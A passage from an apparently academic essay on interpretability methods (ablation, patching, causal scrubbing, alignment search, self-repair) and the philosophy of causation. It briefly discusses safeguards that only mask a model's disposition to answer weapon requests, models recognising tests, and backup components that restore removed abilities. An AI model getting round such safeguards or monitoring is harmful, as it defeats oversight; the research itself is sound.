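
In other networks the direction of the effect could change too. Suppose a component makes refusal more likely for English prompts and less likely for Zulu ones. The component affects refusal in both languages, but knowing this is not enough to predict what changing it will do. A developer who strengthened it after testing only in English would make the model less safe in Zulu.

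Woodward distinguishes two ways in which a relation between a cause C and an effect E may hold up. It is invariant if it continues to hold when interventions change C. It is insensitive if it continues to hold when background conditions change, meaning anything other than C and E. (In a later blog post, *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, stability under background changes counts as one variety of invariance, and "range of invariance" here covers both.)

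When x2 = 0.5, the rule "the output equals h1" holds for any value from zero upwards that an experimenter gives h1, but it fails as soon as x2 rises above 1. A researcher who varied only h1 would find the rule perfectly invariant and have no reason to suspect that it depends on x2.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Woodward calls a causal claim sensitive if modest changes in the circumstances would make it false. For example, scratching one's nose can break a bottle if a friend has promised to throw a rock at the bottle as soon as the scratching starts, but it would no longer do so if the friend went home. The claim that a rock will break a bottle by hitting it squarely is much less sensitive, because it holds at almost any hour, in almost any weather, and ten feet to the left or right.

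Lewis, who introduced the idea, gave a more extreme example. He writes a strong letter of recommendation, and an applicant gets a job that would have gone to someone else. That person takes a different job, displacing another applicant, and so on. As a result, people who would never have met marry and have children, who eventually die. Without the letter, these children would not have existed and so would not have died. Lewis's theory therefore implies that the letter caused their deaths, though the causation is comparatively sensitive. Woodward reports that every audience laughed at this claim.

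Woodward argues that Lewis's two conditionals are not equally important. People care mainly whether "if c, then e" still holds when circumstances change, and less whether "if not c, then not e" does. In Lewis's example, a letter he writes leads to the births of people who later die. "No letter, no death" is fairly robust, because those people would not exist in most situations where Lewis writes no letter. "Letter, therefore death" is fragile, because it would fail if somebody's great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier.

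The unit h1 follows the same pattern. If h1 is 0, the output is 0 whatever x2 is, but "if h1 is 3, the output is 3" fails once x2 exceeds 1. Ablation tests only the first of these conditionals, so a researcher could remove h1 under a thousand conditions, find an output of 0 each time, and still not know under which conditions h1 produces an output when left in place.

Insensitivity is also different from having no exceptions. The rule "the output equals h1" has no exceptions in the tested range but fails just outside it. Woodward's example of the reverse is the second law of thermodynamics, which has exceptions but holds for almost every arrangement of the molecules in a mole of gas.

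How sensitive a relation seems depends on which changes people take seriously. Woodward imagines a gene variant that produces a certain trait only if the embryo develops between 15 and 18 °C. If other temperatures are common where the organism lives, people would naturally call the relation sensitive. A measurable scale sometimes helps in judging how large a change is. For a driver who skids on ice at 60 mph, a skid at 55 is closer to what happened than one at 30. Prompts have no agreed scale of this kind, and a tiny edit to the text, such as replacing one word, may change the activations a lot.

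People can also disagree about whether a change is too far-fetched to matter. Woodward suggests avoiding this dispute by naming a set of changes and asking whether the relation holds under them. We may disagree about whether a steel barrier in front of the bottle is a large departure from reality, but we can agree that the rock would not break the bottle with the barrier there.

### Wider range and deeper explanation

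"The car accelerated because Mary pressed the pedal" is a true but shallow explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that an explanation is deeper when its generalisation is invariant over a wider range of conditions for the same object, rather than over a wider range of objects. For neural networks, this suggests that an account of one model that holds across many kinds of input explains that model more deeply than an account that fits ten models on one kind of input.

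One of their examples is a formula that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives:

height = a₁ · water + a₂ · fertiliser + error

The formula explains something if it correctly predicts what a different amount of water would have done. But it fails if a gardener pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A formula with a separate variable for each week's water would hold under more interventions. A theory of plant physiology should hold even where height no longer increases linearly with water and fertiliser.

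Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that the most fundamental improvement may be to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law gives the height of a fall as h = 4.9t², with h in metres and t in seconds, but 4.9 is right only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they also cover a fall on Mars. In the two-unit network, the rule "the output equals h1" treats h2 as background and holds only while h2 is 0. Making h2 a variable gives y = ReLU(h1 − 5·h2), which holds for every input and explains why the simpler rule worked in the tests.

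Hitchcock and Woodward propose that a generalisation should hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, not just at scattered points. They construct a version of Galileo's law with an extra term that is zero only at a few chosen heights. The altered law gives correct answers only at those heights, and they deny that it explains anything. A complicated formula that researchers have fitted to a list of test prompts could have the same defect.

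A causal claim doesn't gain depth by holding under irrelevant changes either. Any true generalisation about falling bodies still holds when the price of tea changes. Testing a claim about refusal on 10,000 prompts that differ only in the user's name would probably show just as little about how far the claim reaches.

Hitchcock and Woodward think that the value of an explanation depends on more than its range. They point out that simple generalisations in biology and the social sciences are often more accurate within their own domains than deeper theories. The complete formula for a language model's computation has the widest range, since it holds for every input, but Millière and Buckner consider it useless for explaining behaviour in a specific context. A component-level claim that holds for a limited class of inputs may be the most useful one available, provided that its users know the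 class.

### Causes that something else blocks

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 3, h1 is as active as it was in the tests, but the brake cancels its effect. Philosophers have studied similar cases in work on dispositions such as fragility or irritability.

On the simple conditional analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) credits C. B. Martin with refuting this analysis. In one of Lewis's examples, a sorcerer will cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass the moment anything hits it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, so Lewis considers it just as fragile as they are, but a blow would not break it. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested.

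A disposition is masked when it stays in place but something else prevents its effect. A glass cup with firm packing inside is still fragile, but the packing stops it from breaking. A poison is still poisonous when the person who swallowed it has taken an antidote.

Lewis proposed repairing the conditional analysis by requiring a causal basis, a property B of the glass that, if retained, would combine with a blow to cause breaking. This handles the case of the sorcerer, whose spell removes B, but not that of the packed cup, which keeps B and still does not break. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, reports that Bird and Choi used masked dispositions as counterexamples to Lewis's analysis, and *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) proposes a further revision to handle them.

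In the two-unit network, the brake masks h1. A different wiring comes closer to the finkish case:

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 1)

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 5·h2)

y = h1

In the rewired network, the brake acts on h1 itself. This network gives the same output as the original on every possible input, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish them. But when x1 and x2 are both 3, h1 is 3 in the original network and 0 in the rewired one. If an experimenter then sets h1 to 3, the output is 0 in the original and 3 in the rewired network.

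Lewis also explains how two conditionals can both be true although they seem to conflict. The sorcerer's glass would not break if something struck it, but it would break if something struck it and it kept B. Similarly, if x1 and x2 were both 3, the network's output would be 0, but if h2 were also held at 0, the output would be 3. The second supposition is more far-fetched, since h2 never stays at 0 when x2 is 3, but that does not make the conditional false or empty. Many interventions on networks make suppositions of this sort true.

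The distinction matters for safety because a behaviour may be absent only while something blocks it. Suppose a model would answer requests for weapon designs. A filter that withholds its answers works like packing. Sending such requests to a stricter model as soon as they arrive works more like the sorcerer. With either safeguard, users get no harmful answers in tests, but the original model is still disposed to give them, and a user who got round the safeguard would receive them.

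### Whether a local cause is a real cause

Under some theories of causation, h1 might not count as a cause of the output, because it stops affecting the output whenever x2 is large. Woodward mentions the unanimity condition in probabilistic theories, which requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in all background conditions within some population. If the population were all possible inputs, neither h1 nor h2 would qualify as a cause of the output, even though the two units together determine it.

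Such a strict standard would also exclude most ordinary causes. A rock does not break a bottle behind a steel barrier, and a shot through the heart might not kill a patient whose surgeon has an artificial heart ready. Woodward notes that brain surgery on consumers would disrupt many generalisations in economics, and that economists rarely consider this a problem. Everyday and scientific causal claims usually leave out some relevant factors, so they hold only while those factors stay within certain limits.

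Woodward leaves open whether sensitive relations are causal in the full sense. People may deny that the letter caused the deaths, call the claim true but misleading, or accept it as a poor explanation, and he does not argue that one of these reactions is always correct. But h1 and h2 are both causes on the interventionist definition, which requires only one intervention that changes the effect.

When a local causal claim is misleading, it is usually because its range is unstated. A blog post, *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, describes Samantha, who is illiterate because she lives in a racist society that denies education to people with dark skin. Someone could say that Samantha's genes caused her illiteracy, since she would have gone to school if different genes had given her lighter skin. This is misleading because it omits the discrimination on which the connection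 depends. Adding "in a society that denies schooling to people with dark skin" corrects the impression without denying that her illiteracy depends on her genes. Similarly, "The unit h1 produces the output" needs the addition "when x2 is at most 1".

Stating a causal claim's range precisely is useful even if the range is narrow. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017) argue in *Stability, breadth and guidance* that philosophers have conflated two separate virtues, breadth and guidance, under the name of stability. Qualifying the claim about h1 doesn't make it correct for more inputs, but it lets a user know when to rely on it.

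Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also prefer to narrow a claim when it fails elsewhere. In one of their examples, a child sees two pairs of pictures and must decide whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child succeeds with shapes and faces but fails with arrows, they conclude that the child's internal state represents at best sameness within a limited domain. They raise the same worry about neural networks, where a causal variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs researchers used to find it. Such a variable can still explain the network's behaviour on those inputs, but a good explanation of a task should also predict behaviour on new ones.

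However, researchers can state the range over which a causal claim holds only if they know it. For the two-unit network, they can work it out from the weights. For a language model, they know which inputs they tested but rarely where the dependence ends. Saying that a component causes refusal wherever it causes refusal does not help, because that is true of any component. Researchers can still report the inputs and interventions they used and leave the rest open. They cannot dismiss untested conditions as far-fetched, the way one can dismiss a steel barrier in front of a bottle, because attackers look for those conditions.

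## What ablation and patching experiments show

Most evidence about the components of trained networks comes from experiments that replace an internal value and let the rest of the computation run. The result depends on the replacement value as well as the component and the input. In the two-unit network, h1 looks four times as important under one common kind of ablation as it does under another.

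### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* lists the usual ways to replace a component's activation f(x) on an input x:

- Zero ablation: f(x) ← 0
- Mean ablation: f(x) ← the average of f over a dataset
- Interchange ablation: f(x) ← f(x̃), the activation on a different input x̃

When experimenters draw x̃ at random, they usually call the procedure resampling ablation.

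Suppose again that the two-unit network's observed distribution is uniform over inputs with x1 between 1 and 3 and x2 between 0 and 1. The brake h2 is then always 0 and the output equals h1.

| Ablation of h1 | Replacement value | Change in output at x1 = 3 | Change in output at x1 = 2 | Mean change over the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resampling | h1 on a random input | 1 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.67 |

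At x1 = 2, mean ablation replaces 2 with 2 and has no effect, although h1 alone produces the output there.

Mean and resampling ablation remove the information a component carries about the particular input. If a component had the value 5 on every input, neither method would change anything, but zero ablation might break the network. A component can therefore be necessary for the network to work and still show no effect under mean or resampling ablation. Zero ablation, however, can put the network into states it never reaches by itself.

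### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the network runs on one input, called the base, and the experimenter chooses a second input, called the source, to supply the replacement value.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* gives an example of patching in a model that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. While the model processed a recording of rain, the first MLP's activation was replaced with its activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. This raised the model's score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed its answer. The same happened with the second and third MLPs, but not with later ones. The paper concludes that the early layers are causally responsible for the vacuum cleaner prediction. That conclusion is reasonable for these two recordings, but the example does not show how many other pairs of sounds would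 give the same result.

Interchange interventions need a new forward pass for every component. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation, which estimates the change in a measure M of the output from its gradient, the rate at which M responds to tiny changes in the activation:

ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components. But the estimate can be badly wrong when the effect of changing a component is not proportional to the size of the change. In the two-unit network at x1 = 3 and x2 = 3, tiny changes in h1 have no effect, so the estimate is 0 for every replacement value, even h1 = 12, which raises the output to 2.

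### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others proposed in 2022, tests a whole explanation of a network's behaviour at once. The explanation must specify what information each component passes on, and this determines which inputs are interchangeable for that component. The experimenter replaces each component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen interchangeable input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

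Under the explanation that h1 produces the output and h2 contributes nothing, the experimenter may replace h1 only with its value on inputs that have the same x1, but may replace h2 with its value on any input. If x2 never exceeds 1, h2 is always 0, so scrubbing changes nothing.

Now suppose that x1 is always 3, and that x2 is 0.5 on 90 per cent of inputs and 3 on the rest. In 18 per cent of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), scrubbing changes the output by switching the brake on where it was off, or off where it was on. The wrong explanation still predicts the output correctly 82 per cent of the time, because the inputs that contradict it are rare.

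### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

Interventions can also test whether a network carries out a simpler procedure that people understand. A simpler causal model H is a causal abstraction of a network L if the two respond to interventions in matching ways. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a formal definition. It uses a translation τ from the network's values to those of the simpler model, and requires that

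τ(L after intervention I on input x) = H after intervention τ(I) on input τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention I.

One of their examples is a network that decides whether two statements p and q are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. With rounded weights, it computes

u1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

u2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = u1 + u2 − 1.8

A positive output means "true", and the network gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we propose that u1 stores p and u2 stores q. To test this, take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. If u1 stored p, inserting its value from the source would change the stored p to 1, and the network should answer "true". After the insertion, u1 is 0.60, u2 is still 0.94, and the output is −0.26, which means "false". The simple procedure is therefore not a causal abstraction of this network under the proposed matching of variables.

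Exact matches are rare in networks that perform complex tasks, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Let N(b, s) be the network's answer on base b after the swap from source s, and let H(b, s) be the answer that the simpler model predicts. For n inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

where the square bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

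The small network has four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping u1 fails only for the pair above, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94 per cent, but even a model that predicted "false" for every swap would score 81 per cent. The score also depends on which pairs are tested. It is 100 per cent with only sources in which q is false, and 75 per cent with only the base p = 0, q = 1.

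### Distributed alignment search

The proposal about u1 and u2 failed because the network stores p and q along directions that combine both units. Distributed alignment search looks for such directions. It swaps a subspace, meaning one or more directions, instead of individual units:

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_b + P₁ R h_s)

Here h_b and h_s are the lists of activations on the base and the source. The matrix R rotates them into new coordinates. P₁ keeps the coordinates that the experimenter wants to swap, P₀ keeps all the others, and R⁻¹ rotates the combined list back. For a single direction d of length 1, the formula reduces to

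h_new = h_b + (d·h_s − d·h_b) d

where d·h measures how much of direction d the activations contain.

In the small network, the direction for p is d = (0.94, 0.34). The base has h_b = (−0.34, 0.94), with d·h_b = 0, and the source has h_s = (0.60, 1.28), with d·h_s = 1. The swap gives h_new = (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, so the network's answer is now "true", as predicted. When this direction is used instead of u1, all 16 pairs agree.

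In larger networks, researchers don't know the right rotation in advance, so they keep the network's weights fixed and train R to make as many swaps as possible agree with the simpler model. Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that determines whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). The simpler model first checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. At best, the method found subspaces of the first layer with an IIA of 100 per cent. A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

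These scores call for caution because Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same data they had used to train R, and reported the best of three runs. They also applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. A high score can therefore partly reflect the number of directions available to the search.

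A perfect score doesn't show what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in the language model BERT that seemed to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so the model had apparently stored the two words rather than their relation. More generally, the same evidence can fit several accounts of a model's internal workings.

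### What the scores average over

Causal abstraction requires agreement on every input, but the scores that researchers report are averages.

| Method | What the average covers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | Test inputs | Change in the output |
| Resampling ablation | Test inputs and random replacements | Change in the output |
| Causal scrubbing | Test inputs and the replacements that the explanation allows | Performance that remains |
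| Interchange interventions, including distributed alignment search | Pairs of base and source inputs | Share of correct predictions |

The small logic network has only 16 pairs to check, so an IIA of 100 per cent across all of them proves agreement for every such swap. The equality network takes lists of numbers with endless possible values, so a score of 100 per cent there covers only the lists that Geiger and colleagues tried. A statistical bound can account for untested inputs of the kinds they sampled, but not for kinds they left out.

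### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three rungs. Association asks whether two things occur together, intervention asks what happens if someone changes one of them, and counterfactual questions ask whether a particular case would have turned out differently. Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make claims from a higher rung than their evidence, and use refusal as an example:

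- **Association:** Do a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse? If they do, an observer can read refusal from that layer, but the layer might not compute it.
- **Intervention:** Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? This is the experiment described in the first section. It supports a claim about the tested conditions.
- **Counterfactual:** For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change in the activations would have made it refuse? The answer concerns that forward pass and doesn't extend to other prompts without further assumptions.

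They compare the evidence that common methods provide with the claims that often go with it:

| Method | What the evidence supports | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, a simple classifier trained on activations | The classifier can read a concept from the activations | The model uses the concept in its computation |
| Sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features of which few are active at once | The features reconstruct the activations in the training data | The features are the model's own unique set of concepts |
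| Automatic description of a feature | The description predicts when the feature is active | The feature represents the concept described |
| Ablation of a circuit, a group of components | Removing the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | The circuit is *the* mechanism of the behaviour |
| Steering, which adds a direction to the activations | Adding the direction changes behaviour | The model has an internal variable for the concept |

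Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording as well as exaggeration.

Patching experiments usually establish an average effect over prompts, which does not show that a component is necessary. One test of necessity is counterfactual: whether removing the component would have changed the output on a specific prompt. This is much easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, where a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like, so they can run the same prompt with and without the component and compare the results.

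Counterfactuals about concepts remain difficult to evaluate. For example, whether a model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful" depends on which activations count as recognising harm and what else stays fixed.

### Judging methods by proxy tasks

Some researchers think interpretability research should focus less on identifying the true mechanism. In a 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. Google DeepMind also advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting and probing, and to design new ones only when these fail.

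Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported a pragmatic approach by citing Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. On this view, a direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour is useful even if nobody can show that the model itself uses that direction to represent "this is a test".

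Joshi and colleagues accept that proxy tasks are a better guide than internal measures such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. But they argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point out that probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the inputs changed. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that endorses the pragmatic approach, raises the related concern that, by Goodhart's law, a proxy task may become a less reliable guide to the real goal once people optimise for it.

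The two sides disagree more about what researchers should aim for than about the evidence. In the two-unit network, the rule "the output equals h1" would pass a proxy task limited to x2 values below 1 but fail one that included larger values. A pragmatic researcher can add those values without knowing anything about h2, but has to think of adding them. Someone who knew the mechanism would know which values to test.

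### Self-repair

Another problem with ablation is that later parts of a network may compensate for what the experimenter removes. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the most likely next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers respond.

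For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after an ablation. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could not be the cause because the model was trained without it.

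Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers. They also used ordinary text from the models' training data instead of only factual prompts. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

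Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. This could offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda regard the figure as a rough indication. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, the rescaling amplified what remained on 91 per cent of tokens under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

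### Backups and counterweights

What looks like "self-repair" can occur without a backup switching on, because a later component may have been working against the removed one all along. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If an experimenter removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting. The score then falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, which looks like 70 per cent repair.

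Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separated true from false. Instead of simply removing this signal, they set it to several strengths λ, from its normal value (+1) through neutral (0) to its value for the opposite statement (−1). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. The contribution E followed approximately a straight line:

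E(λ) = a + γλ

A component that switched on only after a failure should show a bent line rather than a straight one. Of the 81 directions the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, γ was negative, meaning that the direction opposed the signal.

On this account, zero, mean and resampling ablation are the same kind of intervention at different strengths, and the experimenter usually does not know how strong the intervention is on a given prompt. Two experiments on the same component can therefore give different results just because the strengths differed.

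*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar opposition in runs without ablation. In five of seven model families, a layer's addition to the residual stream pointed partly against the previous layer's addition. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The pattern was absent early in training and developed later. However, it did not appear in GPT-2, the model in which researchers first found backup heads, so it cannot explain all self-repair.

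The GPT-2 case involves sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

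Gong and colleagues identify backup heads by measuring how much more each head matters once the three main ones are removed. Their method ranks one of the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads, chosen because losing them did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, no better than guessing. So the backups respond to the loss of the three main heads in particular, not to any disturbance of that size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise finds that compensation in an image model depends on what the removed block computed.

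Gong and colleagues describe the GPT-2 heads as dormant, but Ahmad and colleagues examined ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed a straight line and were already acting as counterweights. The counterweight account fits those seven heads well. However, one true/false task and one GPT-2 circuit are too little evidence to show that all self-repair works this way. Rushing and Nanda had also considered a single explanation unlikely because the effect was so noisy.

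### When removing a component changes nothing

Even a perfect null result on every possible input would not show that the output is independent of a component. Consider a network with a main unit m and a backup b:

m = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − m)

y = m + b

When x = 3, m is 3, b is 0 and the output is 3. If an experimenter sets m to zero, b rises to 3 and the output remains 3. Setting b to zero changes nothing, because it was already zero. The same is true for every positive x, and for negative x both units are already zero. Ablating either unit alone therefore never changes the output, but ablating both when x = 3 reduces it from 3 to 0.

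Other interventions on m alone can also reveal its influence. At x = 3, any value of m from 0 to 3 leaves the output at 3, but raising m to 5 raises the output to 5. A resampling test would therefore show an effect only when it drew a value of m from an input with a larger x.

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when each is removed on its own, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. As described earlier, a null result may also occur because the component was off throughout the test, as the brake h2 was, or because mean ablation replaced its value with the one it already had, as happened with h1.

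A clear positive result is stronger evidence than a null one. If removing a component changes the output, the output depends on that component for that input and that intervention. Self-repair can make the effect look smaller than the component's direct contribution, but it can't account for the effect. Rushing and Nanda think this distortion is often tolerable when searching for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and can still be detected when self-repair masks part of the effect of removing them.

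### Whether self-repair limits causal interpretability

Some writers on AI safety draw a broader conclusion from self-repair, that causal analysis of components can offer only limited help with safety. Researchers in causal interpretability intervene on a model's components to find out what each one does, and hope to predict the model's behaviour from the results. But if other layers take over when one is removed, the behaviour does not belong to any particular layer. The network can produce it in several ways, much as some philosophers think different physical states might realise the same mental state. These writers therefore don't expect better experiments to remove the problem.

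Self-repair undermines claims that a behaviour depends on fixed components. Saying that layer 18 produces the answer suggests that the answer would disappear without layer 18, but other components may compensate. A developer who removed the components responsible for a dangerous ability might leave backups that restore much of it.

When a backup component compensates for an ablated one, the output still depends on the complete state. In a network whose output is always m + b, where m is the main component's value and b is the backup's, the pair (m, b) is a complete state. Removing m changes the state from (3, 0) to (0, 3), and both states give 3. Supervenience allows this because it only rules out different outputs from the same state. The later layers' weights and the altered activations determine how those layers respond.

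This reply establishes only what the architecture already guaranteed, so it is of little help to a developer who wants to know which parts to monitor. A better reason for optimism is that researchers can study the compensation as a causal effect. They discovered it through interventions, and Gong and colleagues used further interventions to recover most of the known backups in GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues partly predicted from the weights alone how strongly a later component would respond.

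Researchers still have no general way to know that a search has found every backup. Gong and colleagues' method requires the researcher to specify which components to remove first, and the backups it finds may have backups of their own. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different groups, so nobody can test every group even on a single prompt.

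## Interventions that create states the network never reaches by itself

Ablation and patching show what a network does after an experimenter changes one of its internal values, but the changed state may be one that no input produces. In the earlier network with a main unit m and a backup b, setting m to zero at x = 3 gives the state m = 0, b = 3. This state never occurs without intervention because b is off on every input. The experiment shows how the network produces 3 in that state, which differs from how it normally produces 3.

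Researchers can compare a changed state only with the natural states they have recorded. If the tests of the two-unit network keep x2 at or below 1, setting h2 to 0.4 also creates a state that no tested input produced, but the untested value x2 = 1.4 would produce it without intervention. With a language model, researchers usually cannot tell whether an unfamiliar state is impossible or would arise from an untested input.

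### Why swapping parts creates new combinations

An interchange intervention uses only values that the network has computed on real inputs, but it can combine them in a way that no input does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple shape. Suppose that the natural states of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. One state lies at the right edge, c + (r, 0), and another at the top, c + (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

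√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

so it lies outside the disc. The proof guarantees only that some swaps leave the disc. If the states are spread evenly over it, between 9 and 10 per cent of random swaps do.

Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that swapping coordinates between states in a set can produce a state outside the set unless the set already contains every combination of its coordinate values. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The hidden states of the two-unit network form such a box when x1 and x2 each vary over their own range regardless of the other. Features that tend to occur together, such as formal vocabulary and long sentences, would not form a box.

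### Measurements in language models

Grant and colleagues measured the effect for three common methods.

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions: h_new = h + (μ_A − μ_B).
- **A sparse autoencoder** is a small network that rewrites an activation as a list of features. An encoder E computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder D adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation: h_new = D(E(h)). Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises the use of many features at once, so most features are zero on any given input.
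- **Boundless DAS** is a form of distributed alignment search (DAS) that learns the size of the subspace to swap as well as its direction.

Grant and colleagues ran the first two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the third on a language model from an earlier DAS study. They compared the resulting states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. With the autoencoder, replacing an activation with its own reconstruction was enough to cause this divergence, even though no feature was deliberately changed. Grant and colleagues stress that these measurements show that divergence exists, not that the methods or the claims based on them are wrong.

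Some interventions change activations much less. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested steering, patching and added noise in the language model Gemma 3. The changed activations were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, about the range found between natural activations, and their cosine similarity to the originals exceeded 0.99. At two neighbouring token positions, the interventions moved activations about equally far but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption of the model is therefore unlikely to explain these effects. They could still come from a small change along one sensitive direction, because length and cosine similarity measure only the overall shift.

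### The right answer through a unit that is normally off

Grant and colleagues use a small circuit to show how divergence can mislead. It receives a state of four numbers (s1, s2, s3, s4) and computes

k1 = ReLU(0.75·s1 + 0.25·s2 + 0.5·s4 − 0.5)

k2 = ReLU(s2 − 0.5)

k3 = ReLU(s1 + s2 − s3 − s4)

The score is k1 + k2 + k3. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Only four states occur naturally, two for each class.

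The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Mean-difference patching from B to A therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | (s1, s2, s3, s4) | k1 | k2 | k3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
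| B, case 1, after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
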